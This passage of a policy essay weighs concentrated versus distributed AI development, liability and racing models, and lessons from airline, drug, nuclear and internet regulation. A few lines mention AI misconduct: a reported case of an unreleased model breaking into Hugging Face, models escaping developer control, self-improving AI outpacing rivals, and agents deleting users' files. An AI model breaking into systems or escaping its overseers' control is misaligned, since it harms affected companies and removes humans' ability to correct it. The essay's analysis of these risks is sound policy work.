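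Zuckerberg thinks the greater danger is that one company, government or AI system will control the technology. He asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. In his view, the worst case is a laboratory that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself.

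Others reach a similar conclusion while taking the risks of AI more seriously than Zuckerberg seems to. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, says that medicine and aviation became safer because skilled people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and that this is difficult if only the staff of a few companies can study the best models. An AI safety researcher, in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), compares the present to the McCarthy era, when there really were Soviet spies in America, but people later decided that catching them was not worth the loss of freedom.

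Open-weight models are the most direct way to spread this power, because no company can cut off a user who already has a copy. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that rules meant to make models themselves safe would inevitably restrict direct access to them, because nobody can build a general-purpose tool that is incapable of harm. The developer would have to keep the model and let the public use it only through a narrow service. In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of American models, dozens of companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. They pointed out that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

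The argument depends on whether one person's AI can cancel out another's. Two good lawyers can oppose each other in the same courtroom, but an attacker with a biological weapon has to succeed only once, while defenders must identify the disease, develop a vaccine and give it to millions of people. Zuckerberg recommends humility about this risk. He would control dangerous physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change strategy if harmful cases began to appear. This approach still relies on trial and error, although Thierer makes an exception for this kind of harm.

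Zuckerberg himself describes another exception. Once AI systems can improve themselves, one might become so efficient that it commands more intelligence than all the others combined, even with a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. But he also says that a company will fall behind unless it puts substantial capacity into self-improvement. Each company therefore has a reason to shift capacity away from people's goals and into self-improvement, and competition strengthens that reason.

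Critics of Meta's essay raised other problems. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked in Fortune (2026) why Meta thought anyone could control something exponentially more capable than themselves. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* compares Zuckerberg's plan to a television series in which a ruling family with a near-monopoly on dragons splits in two, and both sides keep dragons. Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone*, notes that billions of people running agents on Meta's servers, under Meta's rules, would all depend on Meta. This last objection does not apply to open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

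Defenders of decentralisation can answer that a monopoly on frontier AI is no safer, since it relies on the good character of whoever holds it. Konwinski, who supports openness within limits, proposes a research commons, a shared institution where scientists from outside the leading companies could work on frontier models. He thinks it would need public investment as well as philanthropy, so one of the better versions of the argument for spreading power calls for a good deal of government spending.

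The same is true of the argument from resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise work around it. They make a separate argument about safety in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they compare two ways of dealing with people who misuse AI. Nonproliferation aims to stop dangerous models from spreading, but it relies on a single chokepoint, so one leak or foreign release can defeat it. Resilience puts defences throughout society, for example by repairing software and improving the detection of disease outbreaks, so that an attacker with a capable model still faces many obstacles.

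This is a persuasive reason to build defences, which would be useful whoever makes the dangerous model, but a less persuasive reason to do nothing else. Governments and hospitals take years to replace old computer systems, while an attacker can use a new model the day it is released, so even a short restriction could give defenders time. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that policymakers who fail to invest heavily in resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later. They do not claim that the market will build the defences.

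### The August 2026 exchange

Amodei publicly debated concentration and distribution with Gavin Baker, the managing partner of the investment firm Atreides Management. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* quotes Baker at length. On the *All-In* podcast, Baker said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this. Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast, called the idea "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture, according to Kahn's (2026) *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

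When an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, called the story completely false, Baker thanked him for setting the record straight and turned to what he considered the larger issue. 瓦砾村夫 translated the full post. Baker agreed that AI could be dangerous and believed that Amodei was arguing in good faith. But he saw only two ways to respond, and he preferred distributing AI widely to using regulation to concentrate it in the hands of a few chosen companies and politicians. Quoting Zuckerberg, he said that history gave little reason to expect absolute power to be benevolent. He wanted as many AI systems as possible because that would make it more likely that one of them shared his values.

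Baker also thought Amodei had already lost the argument. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Baker said only an open model had provided a solution. Almost every large company except Anthropic had signed the letter on open weights. Baker also thought Amodei's warnings were helping people who wanted to ban data centres, which made it less likely that AI would ever cure most diseases.

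Amodei replied on August 15 that this was "a false choice". He complained that people in Silicon Valley tend to equate regulation with capture, and capture with concentrated power. In his view, whether regulation concentrates power depends on its content. He argued that fair institutions can take power away from individuals, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage, such as stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones.

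In the same post, Amodei argued on economic grounds that AI concentrates power whatever the law says, because models improve as companies use more computing power on them. Releasing the weights helps somewhat, in his view, but people still need chips to run a model, so power shifts toward the companies with the most chips, which are roughly the same ones as before. He thought good rules could reduce the risks from AI, limit the power of the frontier companies and still leave room for open-weight models. He has also said that he never advocated banning them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

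Baker's answer was friendly and mostly about whether Amodei should sound more optimistic. Sacks took up regulation in a series of replies. He predicted that a federal AI agency would work like a "DMV", the office that issues American driving licences, with models waiting in line for approval while China's developers carried on without the same constraints. According to TechFeed, he also cited Stigler's theory and noted that Anthropic had hired AI officials from the Biden administration. He summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while his own side believes it is too powerful to centralise.

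Amodei is right that Baker left out most of the options. Auditing a large developer doesn't concentrate AI in anyone's hands, and neither does a law that makes developers pay for damage. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they are regulated far more heavily than AI companies are under federal law. He thinks large chains probably find compliance easier, but the public is still better off with food safety rules. The comparison works well for rules about how to run a business and less well for Sacks's queue, because a restaurant doesn't need approval for each new dish.

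But Amodei's evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. He wrote that California's SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below its revenue threshold, but a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a report and disclose serious incidents. Frazier notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them the burden. Amodei also praised the Trump administration's reported plan to test open-weight models when they approach the frontier, but Benzinga says the White House had told companies earlier that month that it would exempt such models. His comparison with courts describes institutions "at their best", while Sacks worries about how an AI agency would ordinarily behave.

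His economic argument creates problems for both competition and regulation. If the cost of computing keeps the number of frontier developers small, Baker cannot count on competition to produce the many balanced systems he wants. Any regulator would also depend heavily on those few companies for information, which is one of the conditions that encourage capture.

### Competing on safety

Companies might also make AI safer to win customers. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and its rivals feel pressure to copy it. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of promises about the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Zuckerberg expects the pressure to come from users, who will not give an AI agent access to their private affairs unless they trust it.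 He even says that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, companies will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests.

*Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, discusses a more technical version of this idea. A researcher known as Davidad now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, down from around 70%. He thinks that training models on written principles makes them good, that heavy training on tasks with automatically checkable answers makes them bad, and that customers' reactions will push developers toward the first method. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that every developer will adopt the better method just because it is better. He also objects to the arithmetic, arguing that if there is a 95% chance that AI systems do what their users mean, the chance of catastrophe is at least 5% and could be much higher,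 because obedient systems competing for resources could still push humans aside.

A developer's concern for its reputation works best at preventing harm when the victims are its own customers. If its agent deletes a user's files, the developer will lose that user and may lose others who hear about it. But if its model helps a criminal shut down a hospital, that customer has no reason to leave. Other customers might leave in disgust, or their employers might worry about being associated with the developer. This gives the developer some reason to prevent such crimes, but the strength of that reason depends little on how many patients were harmed.

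In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. He trusts Anthropic no more than its competitors to set the pace, and observes that it is currently winning the race.

### Why a developer may not wait

The hospital's losses are an external cost, and a company that does not bear such costs will spend less on safety than is best for everyone. Winter and Bullock argue that markets therefore poorly handle the most serious risks from advanced AI, such as threats to national security and large-scale social disruption.

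Suppose a developer is deciding whether to delay the release of a new model for more testing. The delay would cost the developer $200 million and reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point. On average, that reduction saves society $500 million (0.5% of $100 billion), a net gain of $300 million after subtracting the developer's cost.

If the developer is worth $10 billion, it can lose no more than that, whatever a court orders it to pay. The delay reduces its own expected loss by half of one percent of $10 billion, or $50 million. Because the delay would cost $200 million, the developer releases the model immediately, even if its managers are neither reckless nor mistaken about the risk. They would delay only if the company had more than $40 billion to lose.

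The calculation leaves out the customers. If they would also lose more than $300 million in benefits by waiting, society is better off without the delay. But if some of the developer's lost sales go to rivals with safer products, the delay costs society less than $200 million. And if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, delaying this one may reduce the danger by less than half a percentage point.

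*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyses companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Shavell's model assumes that a company knows how much its precautions reduce the chance of an accident, and chooses whatever costs it least on average. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay for any harm it causes, one with too little money takes too little care. It also has less reason to buy insurance, because much of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims.

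Shavell found that a negligence rule can do better. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable precautions owes nothing, so taking care removes the whole penalty instead of only making it less likely. Suppose a court would consider the delay a reasonable precaution, and the chance of disaster without it is 3%. Releasing the model immediately would expose the $10 billion developer to an expected penalty of $300 million. The $200 million delay would eliminate that penalty, so the developer waits. If the chance is only 1%, the expected penalty is $100 million, and the developer does not wait. The court must also determine, years later, which precautions were reasonable for a technology that few people understood at the time.

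The next table shows how liability, insurance and reputation change the original example. The delay still costs $200 million, liability is strict, and the developer starts with no insurance.

| Situation | What the developer saves on average by delaying | Does it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It is worth $10 billion | $50 million | No |
| It is worth $10 billion and the law doubles the damages | $50 million | No |
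| It can pay $100 billion and expects to pay for all the harm | $500 million | Yes |
| It can pay $100 billion but expects courts to make it pay for 30% of the harm | $150 million | No |
| It is worth $10 billion and must insure the other $90 billion, with a lower premium if it delays | $500 million | Yes |
| The same, but the insurer cannot tell whether it delayed | $50 million | No |
| It is worth $10 billion, and customers would pay $160 million more for the better-tested model | $210 million | Yes |

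Higher damages do nothing if the company has already run out of money. Insurance helps because the insurer has the money and will charge less if the company takes care. In the fifth row, the premium falls by $450 million and the company's own expected loss by $50 million. But this requires an insurer that can judge the precautions and is willing to cover $90 billion. If the insurer can't judge them, compulsory insurance compensates the victims but doesn't make the disaster less likely.

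If the $10 billion already includes the profits the company expects from its good name, then adding the loss of that name after a disaster counts it twice. Reputation changes the decision only if it brings in money before any disaster, as in the last row, which requires customers to notice and value the extra testing.

The largest AI companies have much more to lose than this imaginary developer. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn, so on paper it could survive a bill for $100 billion. That weakens the argument for companies of its size, at least for disasters on this scale. But it could not pay for a pandemic that killed millions of people, and its shares would presumably be worth much less after a disaster. A start-up that built an equally dangerous model could pay for almost none of the damage. Exempting small companies to protect competition is therefore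 awkward, because they have the least to lose.

### Racing and gradual adoption

Competition can also make a developer less careful than it would be alone. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each is assigned a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from none (0) to complete (1). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that the world avoids disaster. Every team prefers its own safe victory to a rival's, and enmity is the strength of that preference.

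In an extreme case, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and all the teams know one another's skill. A team that leads the next best by 0.3 in skill can set its care at 0.3 without being overtaken. If it took more care, the second team could overtake it while still being somewhat careful. So the leader sets its care at 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

More competitors make this worse. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead with two teams is one third, and the chance of disaster averages 67%. With five teams, the average lead falls to one sixth and the chance rises to 83%. These percentages come from the extreme assumptions and are not estimates of the real odds. The useful result is that adding teams leaves the leader less room to be careful. The danger falls if skill matters more relative to risk-taking, because leads are then larger, or if the teams care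 less about losing to one another.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. Supporters of transparency should therefore consider what companies ought to disclose. In the model, the risky information is how close the race is. Publishing a company's safety precautions, by contrast, might reassure rivals who fear that it is neglecting safety.

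The result depends on the assumptions that there is a single winner, that care always slows a team down, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Today several companies sell frontier models, and some precautions make a product more attractive. Zuckerberg's remark that rivals copy innovations within months is also evidence against a winner-take-all race, though his belief that a two-month lead is incredibly valuable is evidence for one. The model is most worrying in the situation he describes, where an AI system can improve itself, because a small lead might then become permanent.

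Spreading power among more developers makes it less likely that one of them will dominate the others, but it may also make each of them less careful. How many developers someone wants may therefore depend on whether they mainly fear tyranny or an accident.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly an economy should adopt a risky technology. Each sector can switch to a new technology that makes it grow faster. The technology may cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether it is dangerous, but people become more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster.

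The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Waiting gives people time to learn more before too many sectors are locked in. If the damage from a disaster grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a more powerful technology should spread more slowly, even though delay gives up more growth. Companies adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage. A uniform tax on the technology helps but is generally not enough, since a failure would do more harm in some sectors than in others. It can be better to keep the technology out of the riskiest sectors until people know more.

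If every sector could switch back without loss, there would be much less reason to wait. The case for waiting also depends on how people learn. In the model, people learn as time passes, whereas Thierer thinks they learn mostly by using the technology, in which case a long wait would teach them little. Gradual adoption is a reasonable compromise, because people can experiment where mistakes do little harm. But it governs only the use of AI, so it would not prevent harm from a model that escaped its developer's control during training or from a stolen copy. It also depends on a planner who knows which sectors are risky and has no interests of their own.

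## What earlier regulated industries show

Both sides of the AI dispute look to older industries to judge how far real regulators fall short of Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal planner, and they sometimes draw opposite lessons from the same industry. *Against AI regulatory capture* (Erickson, 2026) cites airline regulation as a warning, while Amodei has proposed aviation as a model for AI.

Economic regulation limits who may compete and what they may charge. Safety regulation sets standards a product must meet, and anyone who meets them may sell it. American airlines faced both kinds from 1938 until 1978, when Congress abolished the economic regulation and kept the safety regulation.

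### Airlines

In the 1930s many small airlines were competing for passengers and government mail contracts. In 1938 one airline executive asked Congress for protection from "destructive competition", according to the Cato Institute's *Airline Deregulation*. Congress agreed and passed the Civil Aeronautics Act, which let existing airlines keep their routes and gave a federal agency, soon renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), control over entry and fares (Borenstein and Rose 2014, *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*). The airlines had already won much of their protection in the statute itself, although Erickson describes them as taking over their regulator.

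As Stigler had noticed, the CAB refused to admit any new trunk airline. It received 79 applications from new airlines between 1938 and 1974, while the number of trunk airlines fell from 16 to 10, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Airline Deregulation* (2006). Even an established airline that wanted to fly a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival. Continental waited eight years for a decision on flights between Denver and San Diego and then sued, as Navasarkian recounts in *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector* (2022).

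The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) had no authority over flights within a single state, so fares within California can be compared with the fares it regulated. In 1965 the lowest fare between Boston and Washington was $24.65. A California airline using the same type of aircraft charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a route only 59 miles shorter.

The airlines spent most of the extra money competing for passengers rather than keeping it as profit. They could not compete on price, so they added flights, bought newer aircraft and improved their service. By the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full, whereas California's unregulated flights had been 71% full in the early 1960s. When the CAB raised fares to help the airlines, they added still more flights. Economic regulation can therefore cost customers a great deal without making the protected companies rich.

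Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) in 1975, the board's own leaders began to allow discounts, and Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. By 1984, 47 new airlines had joined the 23 that had been flying jets under the old rules. Most of the newcomers soon failed or merged with other airlines, and Borenstein and Rose counted only two survivors.

The effect on fares is harder to measure than advocates of deregulation often suggest. GAO found that the median fare fell by almost 40% between 1980 and 2005, after inflation, but said the cause was difficult to isolate. Fares per mile fell at almost the same rate in the decade before deregulation (2.1% a year) as in the decade after it (2.0%). Borenstein and Rose also compared actual fares with the CAB's old pricing formula, which the government still updates. In 2011 fares were 26% below the formula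 price, a saving of about $31 billion. But the formula assumes that planes are 55% full, and in 2011 they were 83% full. Adjusting for this would eliminate the saving. That adjustment is probably too large, since airlines filled their planes partly because deregulation let them cut prices.

Airline competition became less open after the early 1980s. Eight airlines merged into four between 2008 and 2013, and the country now has fewer major airlines than at any time since deregulation, according to GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026). The best studies found that mergers raised fares by 1% to 8% on routes that lost a competitor. Yet average fares, including fees, were lower in 2024 than in 2007, as low-cost airlines expanded. Some critics want more than antitrust enforcement. Sitaraman (2026) argues in *Flying Doesn't Have to Be This Miserable* that the government should regulate airlines as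 essential infrastructure.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept certifying aircraft and pilots throughout airline deregulation. Borenstein and Rose report that deregulation did not make flying less safe, and they found little evidence that economic and safety regulation affected each other. This is good evidence that a government can open a market to newcomers without relaxing its safety standards.

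The FAA's worst recent failure came from leaving too much to the manufacturer. The FAA must certify a new aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but the agency lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing designed the 737 MAX so that pilots of older 737s could fly it without expensive simulator training. It added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor indicated that the plane was pitching up too steeply. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know the details of the change.

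Faulty sensor readings set off the MCAS software on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Boeing had also lobbied for more delegation, which Congress granted in a law signed weeks before the first crash. This fits what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, since Boeing wanted less supervision. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act for it.

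Manufacturers' employees did much of the safety checking for the FAA between February 2009 and January 2025, and American airlines had no crash with dozens of deaths in that period. But delegation failed when Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down a change to an aircraft and the FAA lacked the knowledge to notice.

### Medicines

American drug law is the clearest example of a shift from letting a regulator block products to full licensing. Before 1962, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had up to 180 days to refuse it. Under the 1962 amendments, nobody could sell a new drug until the FDA agreed that it was safe and effective, and the agency had no binding deadline. The amendments also gave the FDA control over clinical trials.

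The drug industry did not ask for the 1962 requirement to prove that drugs work. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 on companies that charged high prices for drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide, which caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although some doctors had received it for trials. The disaster was therefore a good argument for controlling trials, but not for requiring proof that drugs work.

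Peltzman found that the number of drugs with a new chemical formula fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. The number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the 1962 amendments passed, so simply comparing the two averages would be misleading. He built a statistical model that predicted new drugs from earlier sales of prescriptions and doctors' services. It accounted for the earlier decline and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the law had not changed, so he attributed the entire drop to the amendments. The model used only 15 yearly observations, but a comparison with Britain supported its result. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

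Losing more than half of all new drugs would do no harm if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would have stopped prescribing useless drugs as they learned more about them, but sales of drugs introduced before 1962 held up over their first four years. From prices and sales, he estimated that a typical year's new drugs were worth $491 million to consumers before the law and $82 million after it, a loss he equated to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions. He warned that these figures were only orders of magnitude, and they leave out the law's effects on safety.

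The argument is weakest in assuming that doctors and patients can tell from experience whether a drug works, since many patients recover without treatment and each doctor sees only a few cases. After 1962 the FDA reviewed drugs already on the market, with help from the National Academy of Sciences. By 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. That number is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's view that ineffective drugs were a trivial problem. However, many of the products were minor ones or combinations of older drugs, and he was measuring the value of new chemicals.

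Later economists used the British industry as a control and found that drug research had become less productive there too, but not as much as in America. So the 1962 law probably caused a large part of the American decline, but not all of it. Companies everywhere may have become more careful after thalidomide, or may have already made the easier discoveries.

The law also made the business much more expensive to enter. A Cato Institute article on drug approval puts the cost of developing a new drug at about $24 million in 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Inflation alone would have less than doubled the cost. A safety rule can therefore keep out small companies even if it treats every applicant alike.

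Congress later eased some of these burdens without dropping the standard. In 1984 it let makers of generic drugs rely on the original manufacturer's evidence, which opened the market to cheap copies. In 1992 it let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and set target deadlines for reviews. Approvals became faster, but Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The rapid authorisation of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 brought enormous benefits, which supports Peltzman's view that delay can do great harm. The licensing system was still in place, and authorisation was fast because the government had the staff and the motive to move quickly.

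### Nuclear power

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen blamed excessive caution for holding back nuclear power and called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. In 1954 the US Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and set up the system under which they still need a federal licence to build and operate a reactor. Three years later it limited their liability for an accident to $560 million, because manufacturers and insurers were unwilling to go ahead without a limit. So the industry accepted strict rules in return for limited liability.

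The main evidence that regulation raised nuclear costs is the timing of the increase. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and regulators then ordered changes to other plants, including many still half built. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* shows that construction times for plants then under way rose to roughly 13–17 years. Their costs reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. These plants made up about a third of the American fleet, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, and companies then stopped building new ones.

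Nuclear construction costs rose less in France than in the United States. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in several countries and concludes that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. If that is right, something about American conditions raised costs there, and regulation is an obvious possible cause. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that regulation did raise costs, and complains that progressive supporters of nuclear power deny this while opponents insist on it.

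Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that Lovering and her colleagues had chosen their data selectively and had used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. Suppose a company borrows $5 billion at 8%, in equal yearly amounts during construction. It owes about $5.9 billion if the work takes 5 years and $8.6 billion if it takes 14, but the overnight cost is $5 billion either way. Leaving out interest hides much of the cost of delay, including any delay that regulators cause.

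The delays may have had causes besides regulation. Interest rates were very high around 1980, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, so some had reasons to postpone work. American companies also built many different designs, while France's state-owned utility repeated a few. Local opposition may also have contributed. According to Olson's theory, the people who live near a plant organise against it more easily than millions of electricity customers organise in its favour, because they bear most of the risk. This is especially so where local governments have real power.

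A later reform streamlined licensing by combining the construction and operating licences, but it did not bring costs down. Two new reactors licensed this way at Plant Vogtle in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. Builders had started work with an incomplete design, and the main contractor went bankrupt. This is one project, but it suggests that licensing is only part of the problem.

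Three Mile Island released little radiation, and no American power reactor has melted down since. A full account of safety should also count the coal plants that companies ran in place of the reactors they did not build, because air pollution from coal kills many people every year. A strict rule can make the public less safe if it pushes customers toward a more dangerous substitute with looser rules.

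### The early commercial internet

Thierer and other market advocates often cite 1990s internet policy as the model for AI. The Clinton administration changed its mind before adopting that policy. In December 1992 Al Gore, soon to be vice president, said the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks, according to the Wilson Quarterly. In July 1997 the White House published a *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said the private sector should lead. Eighteen federal agencies had worked on it with advice from businesses and trade associations, according to the law-firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

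The framework warned against licensing internet companies or regulating their prices. It argued that business models would change so fast that rules were likely to be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". But it allowed for government action to protect competition and privacy and prevent fraud, and accepted that self-regulation might not be enough for electronic payments in the long run.

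The year before, Congress had passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. A New York court had ruled in 1995 that because an online service removed some offensive messages, it could be liable for its users' posts, as a newspaper is for its articles. A service that removed nothing was safer from lawsuits, so Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to end this incentive not to moderate. With some exceptions, it protects websites from liability for what their users post, whether or not the websites moderate it.

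Supporters say the light rules let start-ups host millions of posts, videos and reviews without checking each one, and that this helps explain why so many of the largest internet companies are American. Entry was easy and many services were free. But the United States also had a huge domestic market, plenty of venture capital and a network whose early development the government had paid for, so nobody can say how much of the success came from the rules.

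Light regulation did not keep the search market open either. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying other companies to make it the default. Google had reached that position without any licensing agency to capture. The outcome has varied by market, however, and in November 2025 another judge rejected a monopoly case against Meta.

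Self-regulation also disappointed some of the officials who had relied on it. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a general online privacy law, after finding that only a fifth of the websites it surveyed followed all of the agency's basic privacy principles. Congress had still not passed one 25 years later. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence in Myanmar. The same year, Congress removed some of Section 230's protection in sex trafficking cases. Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, rejects reliance on self-regulation for AI in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026).

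The internet's rules were also looser than the general law that Sacks and Andreessen recommend for AI, because Section 230 barred some lawsuits that general law allows. Cox and Wyden have said Section 230 should not protect an AI company from liability for its own model's output.

### Which kind of regulation the AI proposals resemble

Most of the AI proposals resemble safety regulation, and the most important exception is an agreement among companies to slow down.

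| AI proposal | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits, as in the three state laws | Safety regulation, but lighter than for aircraft, drugs or reactors |
| Mandatory tests and a power to block a release | Drug law before 1962 |
| A licence for each frontier model | Drug law after 1962 and reactor licensing |
| Private regulators that the government licenses | Delegated certification of aircraft |
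| An antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown | Economic regulation, including the CAB's power to grant airlines antitrust immunity |
| Overriding state laws without replacing them | The 1997 internet policy |
| Protection from lawsuits | Section 230 and the limit on nuclear liability |

Erickson predicts that a federal approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through but keep start-ups out. That might happen, but the Civil Aeronautics Board is a poor precedent for it. The board rejected new airlines, even safe ones, because it thought the existing airlines were enough. An AI agency would be doing the same if it asked whether the public needed another model, limited the number of developers or gave existing companies an automatic right to continue. None of the state laws does any of these things.

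Medicines are a better precedent for Erickson's worry. The FDA does not consider whether the country has enough drug companies, but the cost of meeting its requirements keeps many out. His objection to the fixed cost of audits applies to every kind of safety rule. A staff shortage can also keep companies out. If an agency can test only five models a year, that limit works like a quota even if the law sets none, and the companies with the best lawyers and contacts may be tested first. Fees that pay for more reviewers would help, as they did at the FDA, although Carpenter's findings are a reason to be careful with deadlines.

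The 737 MAX is a warning for proposals that rely on private inspectors, because Boeing's employees were checking their own company's aircraft. The Illinois ban on financial ties between auditor and developer removes the most obvious conflict, but the auditor still depends on the developer for payment and information.

### How far the comparisons reach

People usually choose a historical case after they have formed a view about AI. *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) compares the AI industry with the largely unregulated finance of the 1930s, which makes new rules look overdue. Someone who starts with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, will think of a cartel. The famous cases are also unusual, because people rarely write about rules that work without controversy, such as building codes.

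None of the four histories has a proper control group. California's airlines came closest, since they flew the same aircraft in the same years, but they also had some of the busiest routes in the world. Britain and France differed from the United States in many ways besides their drug and nuclear rules. The internet has the weakest comparison, because other countries used the same network and many of the same American services.

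A six-month review is a small part of the life of a drug that sells for fifteen years, but if Ball is right that a model earns most of its money in the months after release, the same review could cost the developer most of the model's profits. The CAB's critics had decades to collect evidence against it, and the FDA could spend twenty years working out which old drugs were useless, but nobody will have that long to study one generation of AI models.

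The worst harms from frontier AI could also be harder to contain. Governments grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash, and a drug company can recall a dangerous pill. Developers have no way to recall an open-weight model, and an engineered virus would keep spreading after everyone knew where it came from. Reactors are the closest of the four to frontier AI in this respect, since an accident can hurt people far away who never bought the electricity. But reactors are enormous, take years to build and cannot be copied, so regulators can find every one.

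## Measured effects of regulation on entry and innovation

Statistical studies try to supply the control groups that the industry histories lack by comparing companies affected by a rule with similar companies that were not. Economists testing the claim that compliance costs favour large companies have studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) more than any other law. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it took effect on May 25, 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to limit what they collect, keep records and delete data on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

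Many of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose European start-ups closed 100 investment deals a month before a law and 105 after it, while American start-ups went from 100 to 120. If Europe would otherwise have matched America's growth, the law prevented 15 deals a month, even though European deals increased. The estimate depends on that assumption. Johnson's *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023) lists the difficulty of finding a suitable comparison group among the main problems in studying the GDPR, which applies to companies anywhere that serve people in Europe.

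### Websites and their suppliers

Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites. Software visited each site as if from France, once just before the GDPR took effect and 13 times over the following six months. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

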